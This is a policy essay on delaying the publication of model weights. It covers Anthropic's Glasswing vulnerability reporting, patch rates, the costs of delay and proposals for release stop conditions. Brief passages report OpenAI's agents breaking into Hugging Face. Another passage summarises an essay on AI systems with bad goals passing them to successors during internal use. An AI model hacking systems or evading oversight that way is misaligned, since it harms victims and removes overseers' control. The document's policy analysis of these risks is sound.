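In May Anthropic could reasonably say that most of the 90-day deadlines had not expired. By November they had expired for all 1,596 flaws reported before 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed fewer than 40% of them in more than five months. The true figure may be somewhat better, because Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without announcing, and some of its reports may be false alarms. It is still far below the 97.7% that Project Zero achieved with fewer reports, many of them to companies like Apple that can pay people to deal with them.

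Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked it to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance had warned in April that existing patch cycles "were not built for this environment" and that attackers would benefit disproportionately, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026).

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a company that sells information about software flaws, found only 217 fixes in the detailed ledger that Anthropic publishes beside its dashboard. The dashboard shows almost three times as many, and it is unclear why. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger had been overstated. That may be right, but successful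 early patching would also lead to few attacks, so the figure doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed for Anthropic. But *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and another six were of low severity. In October, Anthropic had already launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. The scanner gets findings to maintainers sooner but shifts much of the work to them, and they have the least time for it.

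VulnCheck's count of findings marked as duplicates is more worrying for anyone relying on a delay. It rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Someone else had probably found many of these flaws first. If other researchers can find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending, attackers may be able to find them too.

### When Anthropic released the model

Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June. The public waited about four months, while defenders outside Anthropic had roughly two months of early access before the general release. By 22 May, weeks before that release, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

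So Anthropic waited for stronger safeguards against cyber misuse rather than for most of the known flaws to be fixed. At the start of June, it had said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built such safeguards. Amodei says they were in place when the models became generally available. A developer planning to publish weights can't end its delay that way, because many of those safeguards would stay on its own servers. It would have to wait for people to install patches, or publish while many flaws were still unpatched.

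A developer also cannot wait indefinitely for the patches. In October, about six months after Glasswing began, Anthropic said that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at developing exploits. In June, Anthropic had expected other companies to reach this level within six to 12 months. Defenders therefore had some useful time, but many open-source maintainers were still working through Anthropic's reports when that time ran out.

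### A capability may have no owner and no fix

Glasswing worked best where an organisation could search and repair its own code. Anthropic reported that companies using Claude Security, a product based on a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and it attributed the speed largely to their owning the code. This result also suggests that defenders could have done some of the work without early access to the strongest model.

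Many dangerous capabilities have no equivalent of a software maintainer who can fix the flaw. If a model becomes very good at writing persuasive messages for scammers, nobody can remove people's tendency to believe such messages. Banks can add checks and the police can issue warnings, but these measures only make the scams less profitable.

The comparison is weakest in biology. If a developer discovers during the delay that its model could help someone make a pathogen more transmissible, it can warn a government, but a vaccine would take far longer to develop, test and distribute than the 90 days that Project Zero allows for a software fix. Defenders may also not know which pathogen to prepare for. They could improve how they screen DNA orders or monitor outbreaks, but several weeks of early access to a language model would probably contribute little to either.

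Filtering the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, could be part of the remedy. Thinking Machines thinks this might work because much dangerous biological knowledge comes from particular documents, such as laboratory protocols, but acknowledges that a capable model might infer the missing facts. If the approach succeeds, the developer would be both responsible for the problem and able to fix it. But it would have to remove the documents before training, so filtering could not fix a danger discovered in that version during the API-only period.

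Even in computer security, early access can't deal with every flaw in advance. A disclosure deadline covers a flaw that someone has already found, but attackers who have a model's weights can keep searching for new ones. Software makers can respond by running the same kind of model on new code before they release it, as many Glasswing partners do. Anthropic expects this to make software much safer eventually, and sees the main danger in the period when people find old flaws faster than anyone can patch them. That is a good argument for early access, but a developer can't tell from it how long the period will last.

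### The two clocks run in opposite directions

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a software maker because the flaw will be published whether or not the maker is ready. A period of API-only access is supposed to let an AI developer decide against publishing the weights. A developer that copies the deadline by promising to publish its weights on a set date, regardless of what it finds, gives up that choice.

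A promised date can still encourage people to patch their software. Mistral's private access for security firms was useful in this way because the firms knew roughly when everyone else would get the weights. But while a disclosure deadline puts pressure on the company whose product has the flaw, a release date for weights puts pressure on thousands of software maintainers who had no part in building the model and may be unpaid.

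Missing the deadline also has different consequences. When a finder publishes an unfixed flaw, users at least learn that they should protect themselves. If defenders aren't ready when a developer publishes weights, they gain a model they can run privately and adapt, but many of them could already use it through the API. Attackers who had avoided the API because it was monitored may gain more than defenders do.

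CERT/CC may publish a flaw sooner if someone is already exploiting it, and Anthropic shortens its 90-day target to seven days for critical flaws under attack. This makes sense because the attackers already know about the flaw. By contrast, evidence that attackers are using a model during a closed deployment window would usually be a reason to hold back the weights. Disclosure policies therefore don't help decide how much misuse should stop a release.

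### Time for defence and time for evidence

Disclosure delays are a better precedent for preparing defences than for gathering evidence of misuse. Someone who reports a flaw has already decided to publish it, and doesn't spend the next 90 days watching for attackers to decide whether to go ahead. Glasswing also revealed little about what criminals would do with Mythos, because Anthropic chose users it trusted.

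The windows for Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 were short even for defence. Suppose someone had used Mistral's preview to find a serious software flaw and reported it on the first day. If the maintainers had taken two weeks to patch it, the average for Mythos's findings in May, users would have had nine days to install the patch before Mistral published the weights. Project Zero allows 30 days for installation and Anthropic allows 45. Moonshot's 11-day window for Kimi K3 would have ended before the patch existed. Allowing two weeks to patch and 30 to 45 days to install would require a window of about six to eight weeks, even for flaws found on the first day. The two-week average is probably optimistic, because it presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched.

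The best reply is that a developer can gather evidence by watching defenders. Thinking Machines describes staged release as a way to gather evidence and build resilience together, and says the stages need not end with publishing the weights. Glasswing shows how this might work. By late May, maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. If Anthropic had been planning to publish the weights, that figure would have been a strong reason to wait, even if the company had never seen an attacker use the model. The harm such a model can do depends partly on how many flaws remain unpatched, so patching rates are evidence about the marginal risk of publication.

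This reply is convincing for cyberattacks, and it avoids the problem of rare events because there are thousands of flaws and patches to count. But these counts measure how exposed the targets are, not how many people will attack them. Thinking Machines also acknowledges that it hasn't yet worked out how to measure readiness or what evidence should be enough to move to the next stage. In biology a developer would have much less to count, because there is no comparable record of human vulnerabilities and when each was fixed.

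Project Zero has also learned from its own delays, and changed its rules in 2020, 2021 and 2025 after seeing how companies and users responded. It could experiment because each deadline affected only one flaw, and it could apply what it learned to the next. An AI developer can experiment less freely because it can't take back a model's published weights.

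## What does a delay cost, and when is it worth paying?

Delaying the publication of a model's weights mostly hurts people for whom API access isn't enough. Everyone else can use the model through the API in the meantime, although from only one supplier. But some of the people who need the weights are trying to make AI and computer systems safer, so a delay can harm safety as well as commercial interests.

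### Researchers who need the weights

Some research requires changing a model's internal workings. Angell and colleagues altered Llama-3.1-8B to estimate how often it gives harmful answers, which an ordinary API would not have let them do. The CTEC researchers who fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing needed a copy they could train, as does anyone testing whether a model's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning.

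Government evaluators can have the same problem. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis, but only after Moonshot published the weights. An API-only period meant to produce evidence before publication can therefore delay some of that evidence until afterwards.

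A developer can avoid much of this drawback by lending the weights to selected researchers, although it then decides who studies its model. A delay of a few weeks also makes little difference to most research. Angell and colleagues' 2026 study, for example, used a model from 2024. The delay matters more to people studying something specific to the new model, or trying to warn others about it.

### Firms that run models on their own machines

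Some firms run models themselves to protect sensitive information, adapt the model to their work or save money in the long run. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that 57% of large enterprises had adopted open models and 73% closed ones. Many of the firms using open models could use one that another company hosts, so the 57% doesn't measure how many have to run their own.

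A firm that can't send its data to an outside provider gets nothing from an API-only preview. But it can keep using the best available open-weight model, so during the delay it loses only the new model's improvement over it. It also has to wait for what UK AISI calls a dependable base, meaning a model that no provider can change or withdraw.

Hardware limits how many firms a delay affects. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla lists a setup with at least 64 specialised chips for serving the model. Mozilla describes such models as open but not runnable by most people who hold them. Delaying a small model, such as Inkling-Small, probably affects more of the firms that need to run their own model.

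Open-weight models are often much cheaper than closed ones. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open models and its chief technology officer called the study partly advocacy, but UK AISI also found large cost differences. One run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

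These are API prices, however, so customers can get much of the saving before the weights are published. They miss out on competition between hosts, which could lower prices further.

### Rival hosts and smaller developers

Companies that host other developers' models can't offer a new one until its weights are published. These companies are now large businesses. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, reported that one of them, Fireworks, processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that directs requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models that month were open-weight.

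Moonshot made these hosts wait again in the autumn, this time for 12 days. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. As with Kimi K3, hosts with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement with Moonshot. That condition still applies after the weights are published, so it probably burdens the largest hosts more than the wait does. Smaller hosts are exempt, but many would struggle to pay for the hardware.

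Smaller developers who adapt existing models also have to wait. They can build a product on the preview, but if the model's developer publishes a later checkpoint, as Mistral did, they must test their product again and can only then begin their own training. Hosted fine-tuning would let them start training earlier.

### Hugging Face's search for a model that would help

Defenders sometimes need a downloadable model urgently. Hugging Face did when closed models wouldn't help it investigate the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, including real attack commands and exploit code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the closed models as Claude Opus and Fable.

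The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. The attackers' data, and the credentials mentioned in it, never left the company.

Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, about four weeks before the attack. If Z.ai had instead started an 11-day or 23-day API-only window that day, Hugging Face would still have had the weights in time. With a two-month window, Hugging Face would have had to use an older model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. That might have been good enough, since UK AISI found that V4 Pro only occasionally refused cyber tasks and complied after a few more attempts.

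Hugging Face needed a model that would examine an attack and a way to keep the evidence private. A private API for vetted security firms, like Mistral's, could provide such a model if the victim had arranged access beforehand, but the evidence would still leave the victim's servers. Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack.

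Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that the break-in seemed to be among the first real attacks of this kind, so it is hard to know how often defenders will be in this position. We also don't know whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face head Clem Delangue thinks the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

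A later experiment supports the critic. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that helped Hugging Face, to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers could do the same and attack users before they had an update to install.

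The benefit to defenders is even harder to see in biology. The Indian Express reports that Dario Amodei, who declined to sign an open letter against restricting open weights, regards harmless open models as a public good. But he worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years.

### How a window compares with the open-weight lag

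From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model so far and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. When it required the open model to have scored higher than the leading model, the lag rose to six months.

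The real lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

UK AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on cyber tasks is based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The seven-month figure comes from the simulated network attack, in which GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for GLM-5.3.

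Recent windows are short compared with these lags.

| Delay | Days | Share of a four-month lag | Share of a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 9% | 5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 | 10% | 6% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 23 | 19% | 11% |
| Two weeks to patch a flaw, then 30 to 45 days to install the fix | 44 to 59 | 36% to 48% | 21% to 28% |
| Three months | 91 | 75% | 43% |

UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, because defenders can use the closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. A window lengthens that time slightly, which might be enough for people to install a patch, but some defences take much longer. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* describes a joint statement by three US agencies on 2 December 2026, after American AI companies disclosed discoveries that weaken some of the encryption in use. The agencies saw no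 immediate and widespread threat, but expected criminals to get such capabilities eventually and called for faster upgrades. Replacing encryption across banks, hospitals and power companies will probably take far more than four months, so another 23 days would hardly help.

The same days put people who rely on open weights further behind closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from the first release of a closed model that scored at least as well to the publication of the open model's weights. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Those figures include Moonshot's windows. If it had published the weights at launch, the lags would have been 84 and 52 days. A four-month window would have more than tripled the 52-day lag.

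### When an equal model is already downloadable

A long delay by one developer protects almost nobody if attackers can already download an equally dangerous model. OpenAI was in roughly this position with GPT-2 once the Brown students published their version.

This argument fails if the two models are equal only on average. Kimi K3 came close to leading closed models on popular benchmarks, but The Decoder notes that it was far behind them in cyberattacks and mathematics. Two open models with the same overall score could differ as much on individual capabilities. A developer has to compare fine-tuned versions of both on the capability it is worried about.

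It also fails if the equal model doesn't exist yet. Kimi K3 was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged to be probably the strongest open-weight model in that field. Until Moonshot published Kimi K3, attackers had no open model as good, so a longer delay would have kept a stronger model from them, though probably not for long. By 21 August, Cloutier and colleagues described GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 together as capable of much of the same coding work, and in October GLM-5.3 led Epoch AI's cyber index for open models.

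A cheaper model can add risk even if attackers already have one that is equally capable. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That difference will matter to someone who attacks thousands of small businesses, though it may not matter to someone who attacks a single bank.

Finally, one developer's release can influence what others do. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the Chinese company for publishing its V3.2 model in December 2025 with no sign of safety tests. It warned that such releases strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners too: "If dangerous models are going to exist in the world, why not release another?" A developer that waits might make waiting easier for others, but the evidence for this is thin. In 2019 some researchers followed OpenAI's example and withheld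 their models, but one group's release was enough to make such a model public.

### Does delay widen the gap between laboratories and the public?

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that holding back a finished model can make AI more dangerous if its developer keeps using it privately. The essay is mainly about AI systems that might take power for themselves or for a small group of people. A company could use such a system internally to build a more capable successor. If the first system has bad goals, it could pass them to the successor before the public has seen either one, and a safety check just before public release would come too late to prevent this.

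Meanwhile, the public would fall further behind. Outside researchers would be studying weaker models, voters and officials would underestimate what AI could do, and the company would have abilities nobody else had. The essay therefore recommends against delaying public deployment unless the developer also slows development and internal use. Its main example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then been using internally for four months.

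The author accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse for weeks or months. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because people also learn about risks from each release and a wider range of defenders can use the model. The author also thinks that public deployment speeds up competitors' AI research, and that this may be its biggest drawback.

Most of this argument doesn't apply to a closed deployment window, because the public can already use the model. People saw what Kimi K3 could do from the first day, and they could also use better closed models. A developer behind the frontier can't hide what the best models can do by withholding its own weights. The argument applies more to a private preview for selected partners, which the essay does not count as public deployment. It also applies a little to Mistral, which spent its window training a better model than the one its customers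 were using.

The concern about concentrated power applies better to a delay. Until the weights are published, one company or its government can cut off everyone who uses the model. This is a fairly good objection to keeping weights private for years, but a weak one to a 23-day delay.

The essay's reply to worries about misuse is weaker when a developer publishes the weights. The reply relies on developers learning from each release and responding, but they can't correct copies people have already downloaded.

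### A rule for deciding whether to wait

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied choices that nobody can reverse, such as whether to build on a natural area. They showed that if waiting might bring better information, the builder should count the lost chance to use it as a cost of building now. A simple version of this reasoning for open weights is that waiting pays if

d·p·m·H > c·T

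On the left, p is the chance that publishing the weights would be dangerous, H is the harm that would result, and m is the share of that harm that other models would not cause anyway. d is the chance that, if the danger is real, the window exposes it and the developer acts. On the right, c is the cost per month of delay and T is the number of months.

The value of m depends on how soon someone else publishes an equal model. Suppose a dangerous model would cause its harm evenly over 16 months, and a rival publishes an equal model after four months. Withholding the first model would prevent only the harm from those four months, so m would be 25%.

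As an example with invented numbers, suppose p is 5%, H is $20 billion, m is 25%, c is $50 million and T is one month. A window certain to expose the danger and stop publication would be worth p × m × H, or $250 million, on average. The month costs $50 million, so waiting is worth the cost only if d is above 20%.

| What the developer does during the month (invented figures) | d | Average harm avoided | Cost | Does waiting pay? |
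|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intends to publish whatever it finds | 0% | $0 | $50 million | No |
| Watches for a rare attack and would act on half of its discoveries | 1% | $2.5 million | $50 million | No |
| Lets specialists attack an unfiltered copy and has promised to stop if they succeed | 40% | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |

The 1% comes from assuming one attempt every two years and monitoring that recognises half of all attempts, which gives about a 2% chance of detection in a month. The other numbers are the same in every row, so whether the delay is worthwhile depends only on d. The developer also has more control over d than over the other numbers. It can't easily change how soon its rivals publish, but it can choose better tests and commit to acting on the results.

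However, it should count only what the window adds. If the specialists could run the same tests before the API opens, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss, their 40% is a reason to test the model but not to have a window.

Someone who fears a pandemic could object that $20 billion is far too low for H. If H were $2 trillion, waiting would be worth the cost with d as low as 0.2%, so even the weak monitoring in the second row would be enough. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't support any particular length of delay. For rare attacks, the chance of a discovery is small and about the same in the second month as in the first. If those numbers justify one month, they also justify the next, until a rival's release reduces m or the costs rise. In the first row, waiting still isn't worth the cost, because the harm is multiplied by zero.

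The rule also leaves out the harm defenders can prevent by patching flaws during the delay. In the example, if a month of patching prevented a fifth of the harm, it would save $50 million on average, enough to cover the cost of the delay even if d were zero. This benefit applies mainly to models that are good at cyberattacks, because defenders have flaws they can fix.

Developers can sometimes reduce the danger without delaying release. According to Metro Libre, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and the published model solved 81% of the problems on a cyber test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. The reduction is modest, and someone with the right data might be able to reverse it by fine-tuning, but removing the data didn't require withholding the weights from anyone.

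The rule counts costs to society, and a developer's own costs will be different. Other people would suffer most of the harm from a dangerous model, and most of the losses from waiting fall on researchers, rival hosts and firms that need the weights. The developer may profit from the delay, so it could have a good business reason to wait even if d were zero.

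## What rules would make release depend on what the window finds?

A closed deployment window does little to inform the release decision if the developer would publish the weights whatever it found. Neither Moonshot nor Mistral is known to have named a finding that would have stopped it from publishing. Several groups have proposed ways to tie publication to evidence, and their proposals differ mainly in who decides and what happens to a model that fails.

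### Plans that leave the decision to the developer

Thinking Machines would move a model in stages from limited API access towards published weights, choosing at each stage the most open option supported by evidence about the model and its defenders. It might hold a model back and publish it once defences had improved. Vetted safety researchers could examine the model's internals before the public got the weights, which would remove one of the main drawbacks of a delay.

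To make the plan binding, Thinking Machines still has to settle how uncertainty should affect a decision and what change in a model's capability or accessibility should halt progress. It has promised a fuller framework with stop conditions. The treatment of uncertainty matters a lot for short windows, because most models will advance if 23 quiet days count as support for opening them, but hardly any will if the developer must show that serious misuse is rare. Inkling wasn't a test of the plan, because the company published the model's weights on launch day, about two weeks before it described the plan.

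Tse and colleagues are more specific about what should follow from an evaluation. Their framework of November 2026 sorts models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even for copies that someone has retrained for harm, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with precautions. The developer restricts or stages the release, for example by serving the model through an API while it evaluates whether to publish.
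- In the red zone, the model has crossed a "red line" in an area such as biological threats or cyberattacks. The developer suspends or postpones the release until it has evaluated the model again.

This gives an API window a clear purpose, but the developer still classifies its own model. The framework also recommends a holistic judgement of the model's capabilities, its likely attackers, the settings in which people will use it and society's ability to cope. These factors are all relevant, but a developer that badly wants to publish would have a lot of room to reach the answer it prefers.

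The framework's example of good practice is GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework. Z.ai first let vetted security partners try the model, then offered broader access through an API, and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Researchers later used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox's security fixes into working exploits. The order of steps was sensible, but the framework does not report what the partners found or what result would have kept the weights private.

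### Plans that involve outside evaluators

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that government AI safety institutes lead the work on thresholds and test methods. Most models would fall below the thresholds, and developers could publish them as they do now. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to its health data. Other people could experiment with it in a sandbox without getting the weights. The paper accepts that some future models might be too dangerous for any tier of open release.

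Their scheme removes the developer's control over the thresholds, but it depends on governments to enforce them. The institutes also have different priorities. Özcan and colleagues describe the UK's as focused on the most advanced models and Singapore's as more interested in particular applications. Weights that approved researchers download can leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did, so the middle tier offers less protection than an API.

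Leading AI companies have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let competitors cooperate against security threats without breaking competition law. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposed in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that companies claiming this protection would have to commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The institute wants American models to compete with Chinese ones, which accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American models.

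A schedule puts pressure on evaluators to finish on time, but some developers might prefer to fail the test. The institute notes that leading American companies don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear that rivals will use them to train copies. A company in that position could keep its antitrust protection and blame the evaluator for its failure to publish the weights. Evaluators would therefore need to be independent of companies that want to fail as well as those that want to pass. The institute also admits that there may be only a narrow range of models strong enough to beat the Chinese ones and still safe to publish.

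### The July 2026 dispute over testing

The most public argument about open weights began in July 2026, after reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed an open letter arguing that open models widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They also claimed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers.

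Some critics suspected the leading closed-model companies wanted to protect their business. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. The worry is reasonable, because OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from rules that applied only to open weights.

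In a statement Anthropic published, Dario Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban. He argued that barring American businesses from using open models would not reduce misuse, because the criminals who misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, regardless of where they were made. Quartz (2026) reported that less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. Equal treatment answers part of the complaint about regulatory capture, but large companies can afford delays and evaluators more easily than small ones.

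Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Amodei rejected the letter's claim about defenders and thought testing should settle such questions. A laboratory test can measure whether a model writes working exploits, but it can't settle whether defenders gain more than attackers, because that also depends on how quickly people patch their software.

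Amodei's July statement did not specify what should happen to a model that failed, but his November essay did. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation, one of which covers testing and auditing. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block the release, internal training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

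| Proposal | What triggers a step | Who decides | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged plan (Thinking Machines) | Evidence about the model and its defenders | The developer | The model stays at its current stage |
| Tiered release (Özcan and colleagues) | The model exceeds a safety threshold | Safety institutes help set thresholds and governments enforce them | Vetted researchers only, or no release |
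| Three zones (Tse and colleagues) | The model crosses a yellow or red line | The developer | Restricted release or suspension |
| Antitrust trade (Manhattan Institute) | A scheduled release | Independent evaluators | No release until the model passes |
| Mandatory testing (Amodei) | The model is sufficiently capable | Government, with licensed testers | The government can block release |

Only Amodei's proposal gives someone other than the developer a general power to stop publication. None of the five proposals relies mainly on observing how the public uses the model, although Thinking Machines' proposal includes it. Not relying mainly on observation seems right for rare catastrophes, which a few weeks of it would probably miss.

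### What American and European rules require

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary framework for early government access to advanced models. TechCentral reports that developers can offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Thirty days is longer than Moonshot's or Mistral's window, and UK AISI and CAISI needed only a week for their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3. But this period comes before any outside customer uses the model, so officials can test its capabilities but can't observe what people try to do with it.

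Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out in mid-October that the administration had not published the framework, leaving it unclear which models the framework covers and whether participants may also share those models with foreign governments. If they may not, joint work like the assessment of Kimi K3 could become harder to do on American models.

The system is also less voluntary than it sounds, and Conner calls it de facto licensing. In late June, OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first gave the model to a small group of partners, whose details it shared with officials. Sam Altman accepted the testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Two weeks earlier, an export control order had led Anthropic to switch off its most advanced models for everyone. The government had this control because the companies still held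 the weights. It would have no comparable control over copies people had already downloaded, and little over a developer in Paris or Beijing that chose not to take part.

American states have focused on disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require frontier model developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of test results. Anthropic would also require regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator. Such rules help outsiders judge a release, but they don't make it depend on the test results.

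The European Union has broader rules. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, both open and closed, as does a voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, that helps developers comply. Tse and colleagues explain that if a model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, its provider must evaluate it, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections, even if the model has an open licence. Özcan and colleagues add that because misuse is hard to monitor after publication, the Code encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on their models.

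A developer that moves from an API to published weights therefore still has a duty to track incidents but loses most of its ways to find them. The Code sensibly compensates by requiring more work before release, but none of these duties requires the developer to wait for a particular result from its API. Mistral had reportedly committed to the Code, yet on the day the preview opened, it promised to publish the weights of Mistral Large 4.

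Under the Code, someone who alters a published model also becomes a provider, with duties of their own, if they significantly change its capabilities or risks. This rule could cover the biology start-up in METR's example, which retrains a model for legitimate research and publishes the result. It would have no effect on a criminal who retrains the model in private.

### Five conditions for a binding window

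The first requirement is a list, written before the API opens, of conditions that would stop the release. Some should concern what the model can do. Kimi K3, for example, completed UK AISI and CAISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Suppose a developer promised not to publish the weights if an unrestricted copy of its model succeeded in at least three of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% would still have about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than three times and being cleared for release. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 20 successes, that chance would fall to about 1%, and a model with a true success rate of 10% would almost never be blocked. UK AISI paid $46 to $85 per attempt for GLM-5.2 and two Claude models, so 100 attempts at those prices would cost less than $10,000.

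Other stop conditions should concern what happens during the window, since a developer could run the capability tests without a window. The developer could delay publication if investigators confirmed that a state-backed group was using the model in attacks, or until maintainers had patched most of the serious flaws that early users reported. The patching condition is probably more useful because there will usually be enough flaws to count.

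A binding window also can't end on a date the developer has promised unconditionally, as Moonshot's and Mistral's windows did. The developer can still give an earliest release date, but it would have to say at the start that the date depends on the stop conditions. Customers will object much more if they first hear of those conditions after the model has failed.

Developers should publish the same weights that testers examined. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, its later training, its tools or the way it is released. Under that rule, Mistral's three extra weeks of training would have required new tests, and so would the move from an API to open weights. A developer could avoid repeating tests by finishing training before the outside tests begin. The testers could then record a cryptographic hash of the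 weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that people who download the model could check that their copy matches.

Outside testers need the model's weights, with the safeguards off and permission to retrain the model. Tse and colleagues observe that ordinary tests, which only send requests and read the answers, give a lower bound on the harm an altered copy could do. Even Mistral's private API didn't offer retraining. With full access, however, the weights could leak from a tester before anyone had decided to publish them. Limiting access to a few testers, working on the developer's own machines or in a secure government facility, would reduce that risk.

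The developer then has to publish the results before the weights. A useful report would state the stop conditions, how many attempts the testers made, which version they tested and how much misuse the monitoring could have missed. Details that would help an attacker could go only to the government. Without such a report, outsiders are in METR's position with gpt-oss, when OpenAI said it had set biology thresholds in advance but wouldn't share them.

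### Would developers abroad ignore the rules?

The main weakness of the stop conditions is that no country can bind every developer. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure whether a model could help people make such weapons, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was as risky. If R1 had been as risky, withholding Opus 4's weights would have protected few people.

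A stop condition can include an exception for when a rival publishes an equally dangerous model. The developer could then ask the testers to compare the two models on the capability that caused the failure, and publish if its own added nothing beyond the rival's. For the gravest dangers, a fixed limit should remain regardless of what rivals publish. Otherwise, developers in different countries could keep citing each other's releases to justify their own.

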